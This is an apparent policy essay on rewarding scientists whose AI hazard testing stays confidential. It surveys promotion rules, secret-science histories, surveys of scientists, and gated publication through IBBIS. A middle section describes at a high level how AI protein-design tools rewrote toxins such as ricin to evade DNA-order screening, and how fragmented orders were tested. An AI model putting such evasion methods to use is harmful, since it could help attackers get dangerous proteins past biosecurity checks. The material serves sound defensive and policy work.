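At the Naval Postgraduate School, the department chair requests letters of reference for every tenure-track candidate in September and October, according to the School's *Faculty Affairs* page. Two councils, one of faculty and one of deans, meet in the winter, and candidates get their results in April. The page doesn't mention classified work, and the School distributes its detailed criteria in a "Pink Book" on its internal network. Navy policy for the School has called for equal emphasis on teaching, contributing to knowledge and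 applying that knowledge to the Navy and Marine Corps. That could help a professor whose secret work was useful, although they would still need to show contributions to knowledge.

The Air Force Institute of Technology has its own promotion policy, separate from the rules for the rest of Air University. Its results suggest that ordinary academic output matters a great deal. The Institute's *Graduate School Faculty Receive Academic Promotion* reports that six people won promotion in 2018–19 after an evaluation of their teaching, scholarship and service. Together they had more than 552 publications, or about 92 each, and had brought in nearly $40 million in research funds. Press releases naturally list achievements that the public can appreciate, and some of those publications may have been restricted reports, but nothing in this one suggests that secret work could replace a publication list.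 The Institute's public collection, *Faculty Publications*, takes only work approved for public release, so it omits professors' restricted work.

The U.S. Naval War College (2023) has much more explicit promotion rules, which define research to include classified research. A candidate who wants credit for a classified report lists its title, writes a short unclassified synopsis, names the lead author or contributors, and explains how to access the report. Committee members with the right clearance and a need to know then read the full report in a secure setting.

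This arrangement is sensible, and parts of it would suit a university. A biologist could list "Confidential assessment of a language model for biological misuse", describe their role in three sentences, and name someone the committee should contact. The committee would then at least know that the biologist had been working during the year without publications.

But the arrangement replaces only some of the four steps. The College's committee has at least nine members, and a majority vote counts only if it includes members from at least three of the College's five divisions. If only three of nine members can read a secret report, the other six must rely on its synopsis and on what their colleagues tell them. Candidates also need two letters from people in their discipline outside the College explaining how the record compares with the norms of that discipline. The rules provide a way for committee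 members to see classified work, but not for these letter writers.

The U.S. Naval War College expects tenure-track candidates to have "a significant publication record", such as well-regarded books or high-quality peer-reviewed articles. It has a separate track for faculty whose jobs differ from a traditional professor's, where it gives weight to reports on war games and research done for the Navy. Faculty on this track can also receive permanent appointments. The College therefore accommodates people who do mainly restricted work partly by giving them a different kind of job.

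All students, faculty and staff at National Intelligence University in Maryland hold at least a top-secret clearance, so professors can often read their colleagues' work even when it is classified. The university's *Faculty and Staff Handbook* (2024) encourages faculty to apply for academic rank or promotion. They may apply once a year, to a committee that normally has three professors for every two associate professors. Faculty who get a lighter teaching load for research must deliver "a completed research product", a phrase that seems broad enough to cover a classified report.

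Even so, its faculty may find it harder to write for outsiders. They need a security review before publicly releasing work on any subject where they have had access to classified information, and their supervisor must agree before they submit it. An academic who has tested chatbots under a broad NDA may have a similar problem with later papers.

An ordinary university could not copy these colleges exactly, because the government owns their secrets, employs their professors, and can give the promotion committee security clearance. In AI hazard assessment, the secret information belongs to a company that has no particular reason to show it to a biology department.

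### Reputation inside the weapons laboratories

At the American weapons laboratories, most of a scientist's colleagues could see the work, but hardly anyone else could. The historian Peter Westwick argues in *Secret Science* (2000) that the national laboratories built a classified community after the Second World War. Scientists with clearances wrote reports for one another and met at secret conferences, so they could criticise each other's work and earn recognition for it much as other scientists did, but within a smaller group.

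In *The Death of the Authors of Death* (2003), Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who did fieldwork at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, describes how weapons designers passed on much of their knowledge by word of mouth and by training younger colleagues. They made their reputations largely through internal reviews and nuclear tests, and papers mattered much less than at a university. A designer could therefore be famous within the laboratory and almost unknown outside it.

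These studies cover particular places, mostly during or soon after the Cold War, but together they suggest that scientists can have satisfying careers in secret research if they stay in the community that knows their work. Moving to a university would be much harder, because a reputation built in conversation doesn't appear on a publication list.

Academics who test AI models have less professional support than Livermore's weapons designers had. Livermore had thousands of employees, many of whom could discuss secret work with one another. NDAs may prevent two virologists in the same corridor from discussing their work if they have tested different companies' models. Academics also have to satisfy their universities while they do secret work, whereas weapons designers had to do so only if they left the lab for a university.

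### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Secret results sometimes become public, and their discoverers may then receive more or less of the credit. The best-known case comes from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes this need. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps secret a different key that unlocks it. Much of the security of online shopping and banking depends on public-key cryptography.

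James Ellis of GCHQ showed in 1970 that two people could, in principle, communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined the agency, found a practical method, and in 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key in public. GCHQ kept all of this work secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in the United States, along with a method of key exchange like Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced a scheme very similar to Cocks's, which became known as RSA.

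GCHQ disclosed its work in December 1997, about 24 years after Cocks's discovery and a few weeks after Ellis died. The agency had kept dated internal papers, so historians now generally accept that the three men were first. The Royal Society elected Cocks a fellow in 2015. But the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, went to Rivest, Shamir and Adleman for 2002 and to Diffie and Hellman for 2015, and most people still call the methods by the American names.

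This seems fair in one respect, because the American researchers taught the idea to the world and thousands of others built on their papers. Hardly anyone outside classified circles knew about the British discovery, so it influenced few people beyond them. The dated papers eventually earned the British researchers credit for being first, but not the two decades of citations they had missed.

Cocks's career did not obviously suffer from the secrecy. He stayed at GCHQ, where the people who decided on his promotions could read his work, and he became its chief mathematician. A university lecturer who had to keep the same work secret would have needed other work to be promoted.

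The case also suggests a problem with waiting to publish until a hazard has passed. Disclosure had become much less sensitive partly because other people had already discovered and published the same things. Many findings about AI models will probably become safe to publish in the same way, but by then they will no longer be new, and few journals will want them.

These three discoveries were also exceptional. Historians worked out who made each one first because the subject had become enormously important, and nobody is likely to do that for a tester who found a useful weakness in a 2026 chatbot.

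### Changes to promotion rules

A university could make several changes without waiting for AI companies to loosen their contracts. The simplest is to judge papers against the time a candidate had for open research. In the invented example, the assistant professor loses 0.4 of a year to testing and publishes 11.2 papers in the remaining 5.6 years, which is still two a year. The committee needs only an honest record of the hours. But outside letter writers may still count papers in the usual way, and a candidate could exaggerate how long the secret work took unless the company confirmed it.

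Candidates could also explain the work in their own words. Way and colleagues describe some precedents among research funders. In 2021 the Australian Research Council added a 500-word section to its applications where researchers can explain how their field regards different kinds of output. The Royal Society's Résumé for Researchers covers a variety of contributions. A tester could use such a section to explain what red teaming is, but a committee would still have only the candidate's own account of how good the testing was.

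Cleared referees would provide better evidence. The university, the company and the candidate would agree on a few experts, who would sign NDAs, read the confidential report and write letters about its quality without describing the hazard. The letters would need careful wording because a tenure file may not stay confidential. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled that the University of Pennsylvania had no privilege to withhold peer reviews from a federal investigation of discrimination.

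Finding enough referees might be harder than protecting the letters. If a university wants six referees and 40% of the people it asks agree, it would have to ask about 15, and there may not be 15 experts on a particular biological hazard who are independent of both the candidate and the company. It would be more realistic to use two cleared referees, plus ordinary letters about the candidate's open work. The cleared referees might still find it hard to compare the candidate with others, since they would rarely have seen anyone else's confidential reports.

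An attested letter requires less access. A company or government institute would confirm that the candidate did the work, and say how long it took and what happened as a result. The U.S. Naval War College already accepts optional letters from research sponsors and from organisations that have used a candidate's work. A committee would learn a lot from a statement such as "The candidate found a serious failure that nobody else had reported, and we changed the safeguards before release", which would not help an attacker.

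The company writing the letter is also the customer, so it may write warmly about someone who was pleasant and discreet, and coolly about someone whose finding delayed a launch. It may also write every tester the same letter. A standard form would reduce these problems, especially if it required facts that somebody could later check, such as the number of hours worked, the candidate's exact role and whether the company acted on the finding. In the most important cases, a government institute that had seen the evidence could also sign. The contract should promise the letter, because a tester who has to ask for it afterwards has a reason to avoid annoying the company.

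A longer tenure clock would make up for the lost time. The U.S. Naval War College lets tenure-track faculty ask to stop their promotion clock because of family circumstances, military deployment or "other special situations", normally for no more than two years in all. A university could treat confidential hazard work as one of those situations. The assistant professor in the example would need about five months to make up for the lost 0.8 of a paper, so a one-year extension would be more than enough.

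But extensions don't always help the people they are meant for. Heather Antecol, Kelly Bedard and Jenna Stearns (2018) studied American economics departments that stopped the tenure clock for both mothers and fathers. They found that men became more likely to win tenure in their first job and women less likely, perhaps because more of the men used the extra time for research. Secret testing is very different from raising a child, but something similar could happen if universities gave the same extension for a week of red teaming as for a year of it. Some people would gain a year for research, and committees might come to expect more papers from everyone. Extensions proportional to the hours worked would avoid most of this.

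Postdocs have no tenure clock that could be extended to make up for lost time. The postdoc in the example lost a full year of research time and would need another year's salary to get it back. A company that wants half of a postdoc's time for two years could pay for a third year of open research, which would cost very little compared with developing a model. The postdoc would still reach the job market a year later, and some fellowships accept applications only within a fixed number of years after the doctorate.

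## Willingness to take part

A scientist who expects confidential testing to leave a gap in their publication record can simply decline it. If enough good scientists decline, secrecy will make the testing itself worse, as well as making it harder to check. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Scientists value publishing.
2. Restricted work gives them less of it.
3. Pay and a sense of purpose don't make up the difference.
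4. The people who decline are hard to replace.

Much of the evidence concerns people looking for industry jobs or American biologists working under security rules. Neither group was testing chatbots, so this evidence applies to AI hazard assessment only by analogy.

### What publishing is worth to a scientist

Economists have tried to put a price on publishing by comparing salaries. *The Price of Silence*, by Sauermann and Roach, starts from the economist Scott Stern's 2004 finding that firms which restrict publishing offer higher wages. A simple comparison of salaries can hide this, because the strongest candidates may get offers with both more money and more freedom. Stern therefore studied postdoctoral biologists with several job offers and compared the offers each person received. Offers with more scientific freedom tended to pay less, but this result depended heavily on comparing offers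 made to the same person.

A wage gap shows what firms have to pay, which may differ a lot from what publishing is worth to a particular scientist. People who care little about publishing will take the secretive jobs first. A firm that needs only a few of them may pay hardly anything extra, however much everyone else would mind.

Sauermann and Roach therefore asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept for industrial research jobs that differed only in their publishing rules. A hypothetical scientist who would take $100,000 a year at a firm that allowed publishing and $115,000 at one that didn't would value publishing at $15,000 a year. The answers varied widely. Some people would have given up publishing for no extra pay, and some seemed to think of it as a burden.

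Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, report similar results for more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money. But among those most likely to seek industrial research jobs, over a third would have given it up for no extra pay.

Candidates who thought themselves very able, and those who had trained at leading institutions, wanted more extra pay in return for not publishing. A company that hired only people who didn't mind secrecy might therefore end up with weaker scientists. It might have struggled to hire the others anyway, since they asked for more money even when they could publish. Candidates' opinions of their own ability are also an imperfect sign of it.

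Many scientists value publishing, but a good number don't value it much. A developer that needs six testers may have no trouble finding six who are happy to sign an NDA, but it will have more trouble if it needs six specific people.

### From job seekers to part-time assessors

These prices don't directly apply to a professor who tests models a few days a month, partly because the people who would give up publishing without extra pay were likely to go into industry. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that PhD students who preferred industry cared less about the rewards of academic science, and more about salary, than those who wanted academic careers. So the share of university scientists who would give up publishing without extra pay is probably below a third.

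Someone who takes a confidential job may stop publishing altogether, but a part-time assessor gives up only a little publishing. A few hours of red teaming a year are unlikely to reduce anyone's number of papers, and question writers may even gain one. Restricted work reduces publishing mostly when it involves long confidential projects, such as the one that took half of the hypothetical postdoc's time.

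It also matters that a part-time assessor's promotions still come from a university, not from the firm that wanted the secrecy.

One result from the job-seeker research could reverse for academics. According to *The Price of Silence*, scientists who valued publications mainly for their use in the job market wanted less extra pay to give up publishing than those who published to advance knowledge. Presumably a higher salary is a good substitute for a publication that someone wanted only to raise their salary. But an academic needs publications to get tenure, and a testing fee can't replace them. An ambitious young biologist might therefore want a very large fee for temporary work with an AI company, even if a drug company could hire them cheaply.

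### Whether purpose makes up for publications

Sauermann and Roach found that people wanted more money to give up publishing if they cared about recognition from their peers or about contributing to society, and less if they cared a lot about money. This might suggest that public-spirited scientists will avoid confidential testing.

The survey was about industrial research jobs in general, so its findings don't necessarily apply to hazard assessment. A scientist who publishes in order to be useful may feel that a secret drug project wastes their work, at least until there is a drug, but a hazard test can be useful within days. David Relman's secret tests changed a chatbot before its release, and such a scientist might prefer that kind of work to writing another paper.

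A sense of purpose motivates testers less if they never learn what came of their work. A company could fix this at almost no cost by telling its testers, in confidence, which findings it had acted on. This wouldn't satisfy testers who want recognition, though, because their peers still wouldn't know what they had done.

### Biologists under security rules

Surveys of job seekers record what people say they would do. Some evidence about what scientists have actually done comes from American biology after the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001.

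The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and the National Research Council surveyed life scientists in 2007 and reported the results in 2009 (*Survey samples life scientists' views on 'dual use' research and bioterrorism*, 2009). They invited 10,000 AAAS members, and 1,570 (15.7%) completed the questionnaire (National Academies, *Results of the Survey*). Others answered part of it.

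Of the 1,744 people who answered a question about their own behaviour, 260 (15%) had changed how they conducted or managed research because they worried that someone might misuse it for bioterrorism. People could report more than one change. The most common, which 156 people reported, was talking less about their work. Seventy-two had decided not to work with particular people, 69 had dropped a specific project or experiment, 58 had decided not to seek funding for one, and 49 had left an area of research. Only 24 had decided not to submit a paper.

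Journal editors would not see most of these decisions. The American Society for Microbiology had screened more than 16,000 manuscripts for dual-use concerns, and by the published count, authors modified four and two never appeared. Specialists missed these decisions too. At a biosecurity forum in Budapest in 2008, 43 of 59 people in an informal poll guessed that fewer than ten American life scientists had taken such steps.

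The response rate is so low that the 15% is unreliable. If none of the people who skipped the question had changed anything, the true figure would be 2.6% of those invited. People with a stake in the subject may well have been more willing to reply. A quarter of the respondents said they had worked with select agents, the dangerous pathogens and toxins that American laboratories must register to keep. The National Academies' committee thought this seemed high, since fewer than 10% of the country's life scientists could legally have been working with them at the time.

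The wording of the question is a bigger problem for the argument about secrecy than the response rate is. The question was about changes people made because they feared misuse. A biologist who drops a project for that reason is reacting to the danger, and might have dropped it even with a guaranteed paper in *Nature*. The survey shows that some scientists avoid hazardous subjects, but not that publishing restrictions are the reason. Academics were also less likely to have changed anything (12%) than scientists in industry (19%) or government (21%), perhaps because fewer of them thought their work was dual-use.

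Only 23% of respondents agreed that funders would be less likely to support research with dual-use potential, while 42% disagreed.

A smaller survey about the rules themselves drew much stronger responses. The National Academies cite a report from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, in which all 28 responding scientists said they had abandoned at least one select-agent project because of new security regulations. All 28 had also ended or changed an international collaboration. The sample is small, and scientists who were angry about the regulations had more reason to respond.

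Publication records offer a check on both surveys because they don't depend on who chooses to reply. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) counted papers and authors in research on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus. The two laws had tightened control of select agents. According to *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015), laboratories had to register, submit the fingerprints of everyone who needed access, and wait for the government to check each person.

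Researchers did not flee the field after 2002. The number of papers rose, more people wrote them, and newcomers kept arriving. But the work seemed to become less efficient. Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* reports that papers per million dollars of funding fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola, while holding steady for Klebsiella, a bacterium used for comparison. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) summarized the result as research that the rules had made more costly but had not stifled.

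Even the claim about cost is shaky, because the government had greatly increased funding for this research around the same time. If a field gets ten times as much money and publishes twice as many papers, its papers per million dollars will fall by 80% without any new rules. New laboratories also take years to produce anything. The comparison with Klebsiella can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of funding unless funding for Klebsiella research had jumped in the same way.

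The number of people doing the work also seems not to have fallen. The National Academies put it at about 12,000 in 2008, and Morse gives more than 13,000 for the end of 2012. The two counts may not cover quite the same people, and at least the earlier one includes technicians.

So a field can grow under burdensome security rules if there is enough money. This is some evidence that scientists won't refuse all work with restrictions. But most of these researchers, who put up with fingerprinting and paperwork, could still publish, whereas a chatbot tester under a total NDA cannot.

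### What biosecurity researchers say

The surveys contain little information about why someone might stay out of a secretive field. The available testimony can suggest reasons but can't show how common they are.

One respondent to the National Academies' survey thought that tighter limits on publishing dual-use research would be the most effective way to reduce how much of it people do. The respondent added that this would reduce the benefits along with the threats.

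Several of the biosecurity experts 80,000 Hours interviewed also thought that secrecy put people off, though for other reasons. When starting out, one had found it surprisingly hard even to learn what problem they were meant to solve, because nobody would spell it out. This expert listed "fewer people working on these issues" among the results of secrecy. They had also met many early-career scientists who worried about the misuse of their research but didn't know that anyone worked on the problem, or didn't know the right people.

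One person called secrecy "very demoralising", especially for junior staff, who have to choose what to work on without knowing enough to judge what matters. Another warned that people can lose credibility by describing frightening scenarios clumsily. A third avoids thinking up ways to do harm, saying, "That is not part of my job."

None of the eleven experts complained about lost papers or a missed promotion, possibly because the group included policymakers and grantmakers, everyone in it was at least mid-career, and the question was about managing dangerous information. They had also all stayed in biosecurity, and anyone driven out by secrecy was presumably harder to find and interview.

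Scientists' reasons for not taking part still matter, because a right to publish would not address most of them. It would not persuade a biologist who finds the work distasteful. A young scientist who has never heard of AI hazard assessment needs somebody to advertise it, which can be done without revealing any dangerous answers.

One expert thought biosecurity should recruit more specialists but never become a mass movement, because public discussion could inspire attackers. Another disliked the secrecy but kept the secrets to be cooperative and trustworthy. A company that finds several people willing to do the same may not notice that others have stayed away.

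### Salaried specialists as substitutes

Even if secrecy deters academics, hazard assessment suffers only if nobody else can do the work. METR, SecureBio, RAND, government institutes and AI developers already employ people who assess AI risks.

Demand for such people is likely to grow if proposals for regular audits succeed. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They call for a rapid increase in the number of auditing organisations, with an accreditation scheme to protect quality. Several of these researchers work at organisations that assess AI models, including METR, so they know the shortage first-hand but also have an interest in the field's growth.

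Some of this work would suit salaried staff much better than professors. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. They propose continuous automated monitoring, with a fresh review after a major release or a serious incident. A professor with lectures to give can't interrupt other work whenever a company updates a model, but a full-time assessor can, and will also remember how the previous version behaved.

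Salaried staff's work is easier to keep secret, since they can work in one protected office and get proper training in what not to say. They also avoid most of the career harm of doing unpublishable work, because the people who decide on their promotions can read it, as was the case for Clifford Cocks at GCHQ.

Independence is harder to judge. An organisation whose whole business is assessing frontier models couldn't continue if every developer shut it out. METR's investigators admitted to feeling some of this pressure when they wrote about the Hugging Face hack. A tenured professor who is never invited back still has a job, but one who earns a large consulting fee from a single company isn't obviously more independent than a non-profit with many donors. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they call for an urgent search for ways to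 pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Both ideas would be just as useful for academics.

The main weakness of a small permanent staff is its narrow range of expertise, and adding more staff can be a poor substitute for finding the right specialist. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot gives a subtly dangerous answer about one unusual family of viruses, and a general biologist has a 5% chance of recognising the danger. Ten general biologists working independently would have about a 40% chance between them, while a single specialist might have a 50% chance.

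No organisation can employ a specialist in every pathogen, toxin and industrial control system. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some expertise could subcontract or form consortia. In biology, many of the subcontractors would presumably be university scientists, so the problem of what they may publish would arise again.

Specialists can also fall out of practice. Much of the skill a hazard assessor needs, such as knowing why a cell culture has failed, comes from regular work at the bench. A virologist who has spent five years reading chatbot transcripts may be somewhat out of date on virology.

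Relying on employees would also exclude anyone who wanted to keep running a university laboratory or who couldn't move to a city with a suitable employer. If the job-seeker studies are a fair guide, it would exclude a disproportionate number of scientists from leading institutions, who value publishing more highly.

Some jobs would exclude people by nationality. The select-agent law that Morse describes bars most citizens of countries that the American government considers sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. A government institute that required security clearance might exclude far more people, including some who could have tested a public chatbot from home.

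Full-time staff can probably replace academics in running cyber ranges, designing trials, and repeating standard tests on new models. They are weaker substitutes where a test depends on rare and current laboratory knowledge. Losing the two people who understand a particular toxin could leave a gap in testing that nobody notices, even if losing 50 willing generalists might hardly matter.

### Pay, teaching relief and secondments

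Raising the fee may not be the best way to recruit people who would otherwise decline. Sauermann and Roach's results suggest that more money will mainly attract scientists who care a lot about money and less about publishing. There is nothing wrong with them as testers, but many would have agreed without the increase. Bounties are an even weaker incentive, because someone who tries hard and doesn't win may get nothing.

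Money does more for a scientist's career if it pays for research. If a company owes a professor $20,000, the professor could take it as income or use it to employ a laboratory technician for perhaps three or four months. The technician's experiments might produce part of a paper, which would help replace the one the professor gave up. To fund the research, the company would have to contract with the university, which is slower than hiring a consultant but lets the university read the contract.

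Teaching relief directly gives professors back the time that testing takes. Suppose teaching a course takes 150 hours and a round of testing takes 100. If the developer or a government institute pays for someone else to teach the course, the professor can do the testing and have 50 hours left for open research. The university should be content as long as the replacement teaches well.

It is hard to fit testing around teaching because universities assign teaching months in advance, while a developer may want testers within days of finishing a model. An institute could solve this by paying for a whole term's teaching relief and calling on the professor whenever a model was ready. The institute would take most of the risk, since the professor would have the term free for research if no model arrived. Extra months of salary would be more useful to a postdoc who doesn't teach.

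A secondment combines some of the advantages of employees and academics. For six months or a year, the scientist has a secure office, colleagues to discuss the work with, and time to follow several models. They bring recent laboratory experience, and because they have a job to go back to, they can more easily say things their hosts don't want to hear.

However, the university laboratory has to manage without scientists who are on secondment. Doctoral students still need supervision, and work on grants has to continue while the scientist is in London. A year with few papers can also count against the scientist at promotion unless the university has agreed beforehand to allow for it. Secondments are therefore easiest for established scientists whose groups can work without them for a while. One day a week for two years would be less disruptive than several months away, and it would let the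 scientist see more new models, though with less time for each.

The choice of host matters too. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing, in either direction. This is a sensible protection against favouritism but could be awkward in a small field. If a toxin specialist spent six months at a developer and then had to wait a year before auditing one, they would be unavailable as an auditor for 18 months. A government institute would usually be a better host, at least if moving there didn't trigger the same rule.

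The right remedy depends on why people decline, and companies are well placed to find out. A developer could send everyone who turns down a testing contract a short anonymous form asking whether the reason was the fee, the time required, the NDA or the work itself. If most people cited the NDA, raising the fee would be a poor use of money.

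## Restricted publication that carries credit

Some scientists who turn down hazard testing might accept it if a result they couldn't share openly still counted as a publication. Credited restricted publication is reviewed, citable work under the author's name whose full content only approved readers can see. Five tests help to show whether an arrangement achieves this:

1. Does a public record show when the scientist had the result?
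2. Have competent reviewers checked the work, including the restricted part?
3. Can other researchers cite it?
4. Can qualified readers obtain the full version?
5. Does the arrangement contain the hazard?

An ordinary paper gives its author a publication date, a review, citations and readers. Containing hazardous material means forgoing ordinary publication and limiting access, because every additional reader could leak it. A report in a company's safe is well contained but does almost nothing for its author's career.

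### AI-redesigned toxins and DNA orders

The most fully developed example is the Paraphrase Project, a study of whether AI could help someone get dangerous proteins past the checks on DNA orders. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues worked with four DNA companies to test and repair the screening software, and *Science* published their paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in October 2025. The Microsoft and Twist Bioscience report whose reviewers disagreed so widely was an earlier version of this paper.

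A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines the shape it folds into and therefore what it does. Someone who wants a newly designed protein usually starts by ordering DNA that encodes it. DNA companies check orders mainly by comparing them with known dangerous sequences, so a toxin with nearly the same shape as a known one but a very different sequence might pass unnoticed.

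In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a concrete case for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. His colleague Bruce Wittmann used open-source AI tools to rewrite the sequence of the toxin ricin in thousands of ways that might preserve its structure. Two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to run the variants through their screening software. Horvitz recalled on a Microsoft Research podcast that the software missed them.

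The team then extended the test to 72 proteins, 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins. They generated more than 75,000 variants in all, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. They predicted each variant's structure rather than making any in a laboratory, then scored confidence in the prediction and how closely the structure matched the original. Variants that scored well on both were the most likely to work, and some of the screening tools flagged hardly any of these. Updated tools caught more but still missed a small fraction. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told WBHM that making the proteins would be an important check, although treaties against biological weapons might rule it out.

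The team worked in confidence with partners in several sectors for ten months, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. It followed computer security practice by delaying public disclosure until DNA companies had widely adopted the fixes. Around July 2024, it told the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium about the flaw and where to get the new software. The consortium is an industry group that now has more than 40 companies and organisations.

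By Wittmann's account, the main screening tools had a patch within two weeks, and the team wrote the paper within a month and expanded it within two months. They then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years deciding what to include and how to release it. A typical postdoc contract could begin and end in that time. Most of the twelve authors worked for companies or non-profits, where a late paper does much less damage to a career.

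### Access through IBBIS

Much of the delay came from contradictory advice about disclosure. The authors chose a compromise and submitted the paper without certain sensitive details, but the journal's reviewers asked for some of them. The authors then proposed a permanent system of controlled access, which the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, agreed to run.

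A researcher who wants the restricted material tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and how they intend to use it. A committee of biosecurity experts considers the request. If the committee approves, the researcher signs an agreement suited to the material, including non-disclosure terms, and then receives the material.

Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead and a co-author of the paper, described three tiers of material on the podcast. The first holds the redesigned sequences. The second adds whether the screening software caught each one, which would be more useful to an attacker. The third holds the code for the whole process. To sort the material, the authors asked how much easier each item would make an attack for someone who could already download the open-source tools. They used the same question to decide what they could safely print, and the *Science* paper contains a lot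 of information that their 2024 preprint left out.

Under the scheme, IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS could no longer do the job. An endowment from the project is supposed to pay for storage and reviews in perpetuity, on the model of a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford. The plan to share the H5N1 details with selected laboratories failed partly because no comparable scheme existed.

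Microsoft believes that no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard before. That may be right, though the claim is narrow. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* had let authors withhold the type H toxin sequence, but without offering tiered access to it. Biologists have also long had to apply for access to some human genetic data, but that restriction is meant to protect privacy.

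The scheme does well on most of the five tests. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues have had a public date for their priority since December 2024, when they posted *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* as a preprint. But they had found the flaw about 14 months earlier. If another team had posted the same idea in the summer of 2024, their only evidence of having found it first would have been private papers and the word of the people they had told.

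The journal's reviewers evidently took the restricted part seriously, since they asked for more of it. It isn't clear from Horvitz's account whether they then examined the code and sequences themselves or considered it enough that other people could.

Anyone can cite the paper, and a promotion committee can read most of the argument without permission. An outside expert writing a promotion letter could in principle apply to IBBIS for access to the rest. IBBIS would have to decide whether assessing a colleague counts as a legitimate use, and academics would benefit if it decided that it does.

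Access is harder to judge. Alexanian said most people with a recognisable institution and a reason for wanting the data should get it, and that IBBIS would give its reasons to anyone it turned down and invite a reply. A year after publication, neither IBBIS nor Microsoft seems to have released figures on requests, approvals or refusals. An annual count would reveal nothing hazardous and show whether access is as easy to get as the system's designers hoped.

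Restricting access only partly contains the hazard, because a skilled attacker could rebuild the process from the same open-source tools. It mainly denies attackers a shortcut. IBBIS also can't recall a copy once an approved reader has it, though the agreement gives most scientists a strong reason not to pass it on.

A second paper has since used the gate. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (July 2026), Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues tested whether an attacker could evade screening by ordering a redesigned gene in pieces. They cut the DNA for 5,505 proteins of concern into about 700,000 fragments, each 25 to 200 letters long, and ran them through four screening tools. Two of the tools, without further changes, reliably caught sequences from fragments as short as 50 letters, and newer versions of the other two outperformed the old ones.

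The public article explains how the team chose the sequences, compares the tools and shows how detection falls as the fragments become less like the originals. The fragments themselves, with each tool's results on them, are available only through IBBIS. The data access statement is two sentences long, but the first paper's team spent much of two years setting up the arrangement it describes. Because that arrangement now exists, the next team should have a much easier time.

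Both papers report tests of tools that anyone could download, and no AI developer had a contractual right to block publication. A virologist who has tested an unreleased chatbot under a total NDA can't share the results through IBBIS, or any other restricted-access service, until the developer agrees.

### Gatekeepers, costs and exaggerated hazards

IBBIS has a stake in the research it guards. One of its staff is an author of both papers, and the project paid for its endowment. This doesn't suggest that IBBIS treats applicants unfairly, but a critic who thinks the papers are wrong must ask it for the data. The expert committee is some protection if its members are independent. An appeal to someone outside IBBIS would be better.

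Even with an impartial gatekeeper, a professor at a famous university can prove who they are in minutes, while an equally good scientist at a small institute abroad may need to send several letters. At the National Academies workshop, Valda Vinson of *Science* suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design access rules. Participants also listed deciding who defines a legitimate user as one of the practical obstacles to managed access.

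For less hazardous material, a simple access form is sometimes enough, and no committee is needed. To get a collection of papers for unlearning experiments, researchers fill in CAIS and SecureBio's *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*, a web form where they give their name, affiliations and collaborators. They agree not to share the collection without permission, and the form includes an instruction to send an email if nothing has arrived within 24 hours. This process would be far too casual for a working protocol for a dangerous virus.

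Committees to review access requests are expensive. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, told the workshop that academics and small start-ups couldn't pay for managed access themselves and that government funders would have to help. If a scheme received 50 requests a year and three experts each spent two hours on every request, the reviews would take 300 hours a year, not counting file storage and paperwork. An endowment of $1 million that paid out 4% a year would provide $40,000 annually, perhaps enough for a part-time administrator. Few postdocs could endow their own data, so a managed-access scheme for academic work would have to serve many papers.

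Restricting publication also gives authors a reason to exaggerate the danger, since "too dangerous to publish" sounds impressive and restricted data attract fewer critics. There is no sign that the Paraphrase authors did this, but the danger may have been smaller than it first looked. Wittmann and colleagues cite a laboratory study of harmless proteins suggesting that the AI tools it tested may not be good enough to make proteins that still work and also get past the updated screening. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience told WBHM that his company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years.

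The authors could reply that in 2023 nobody had done the laboratory study, that the screening had not yet been updated, and that better design tools may come. These are good reasons for the original caution, but weaker reasons for keeping everything in its present tier forever. The provision for declassification is only useful if somebody regularly considers using it. A gate at least makes exaggeration easier to catch than a plain redaction does, because a sceptical specialist can apply for the data.

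### Other designs

The table applies the five tests to the IBBIS scheme and to some alternatives, most of which nobody has yet tried in AI hazard assessment.

| Design | Dated priority | Review | Citation | Access for qualified readers | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public paper, gated data | Yes | Yes, if reviewers see the gated part | Yes | On approval | Fairly good |
| Closed journal or conference | Yes, among members | Yes | Mostly by members | Members only | Good while membership is small |
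| Vetted referees, public abstract | Yes | Yes | Yes | Referees only | Very good |
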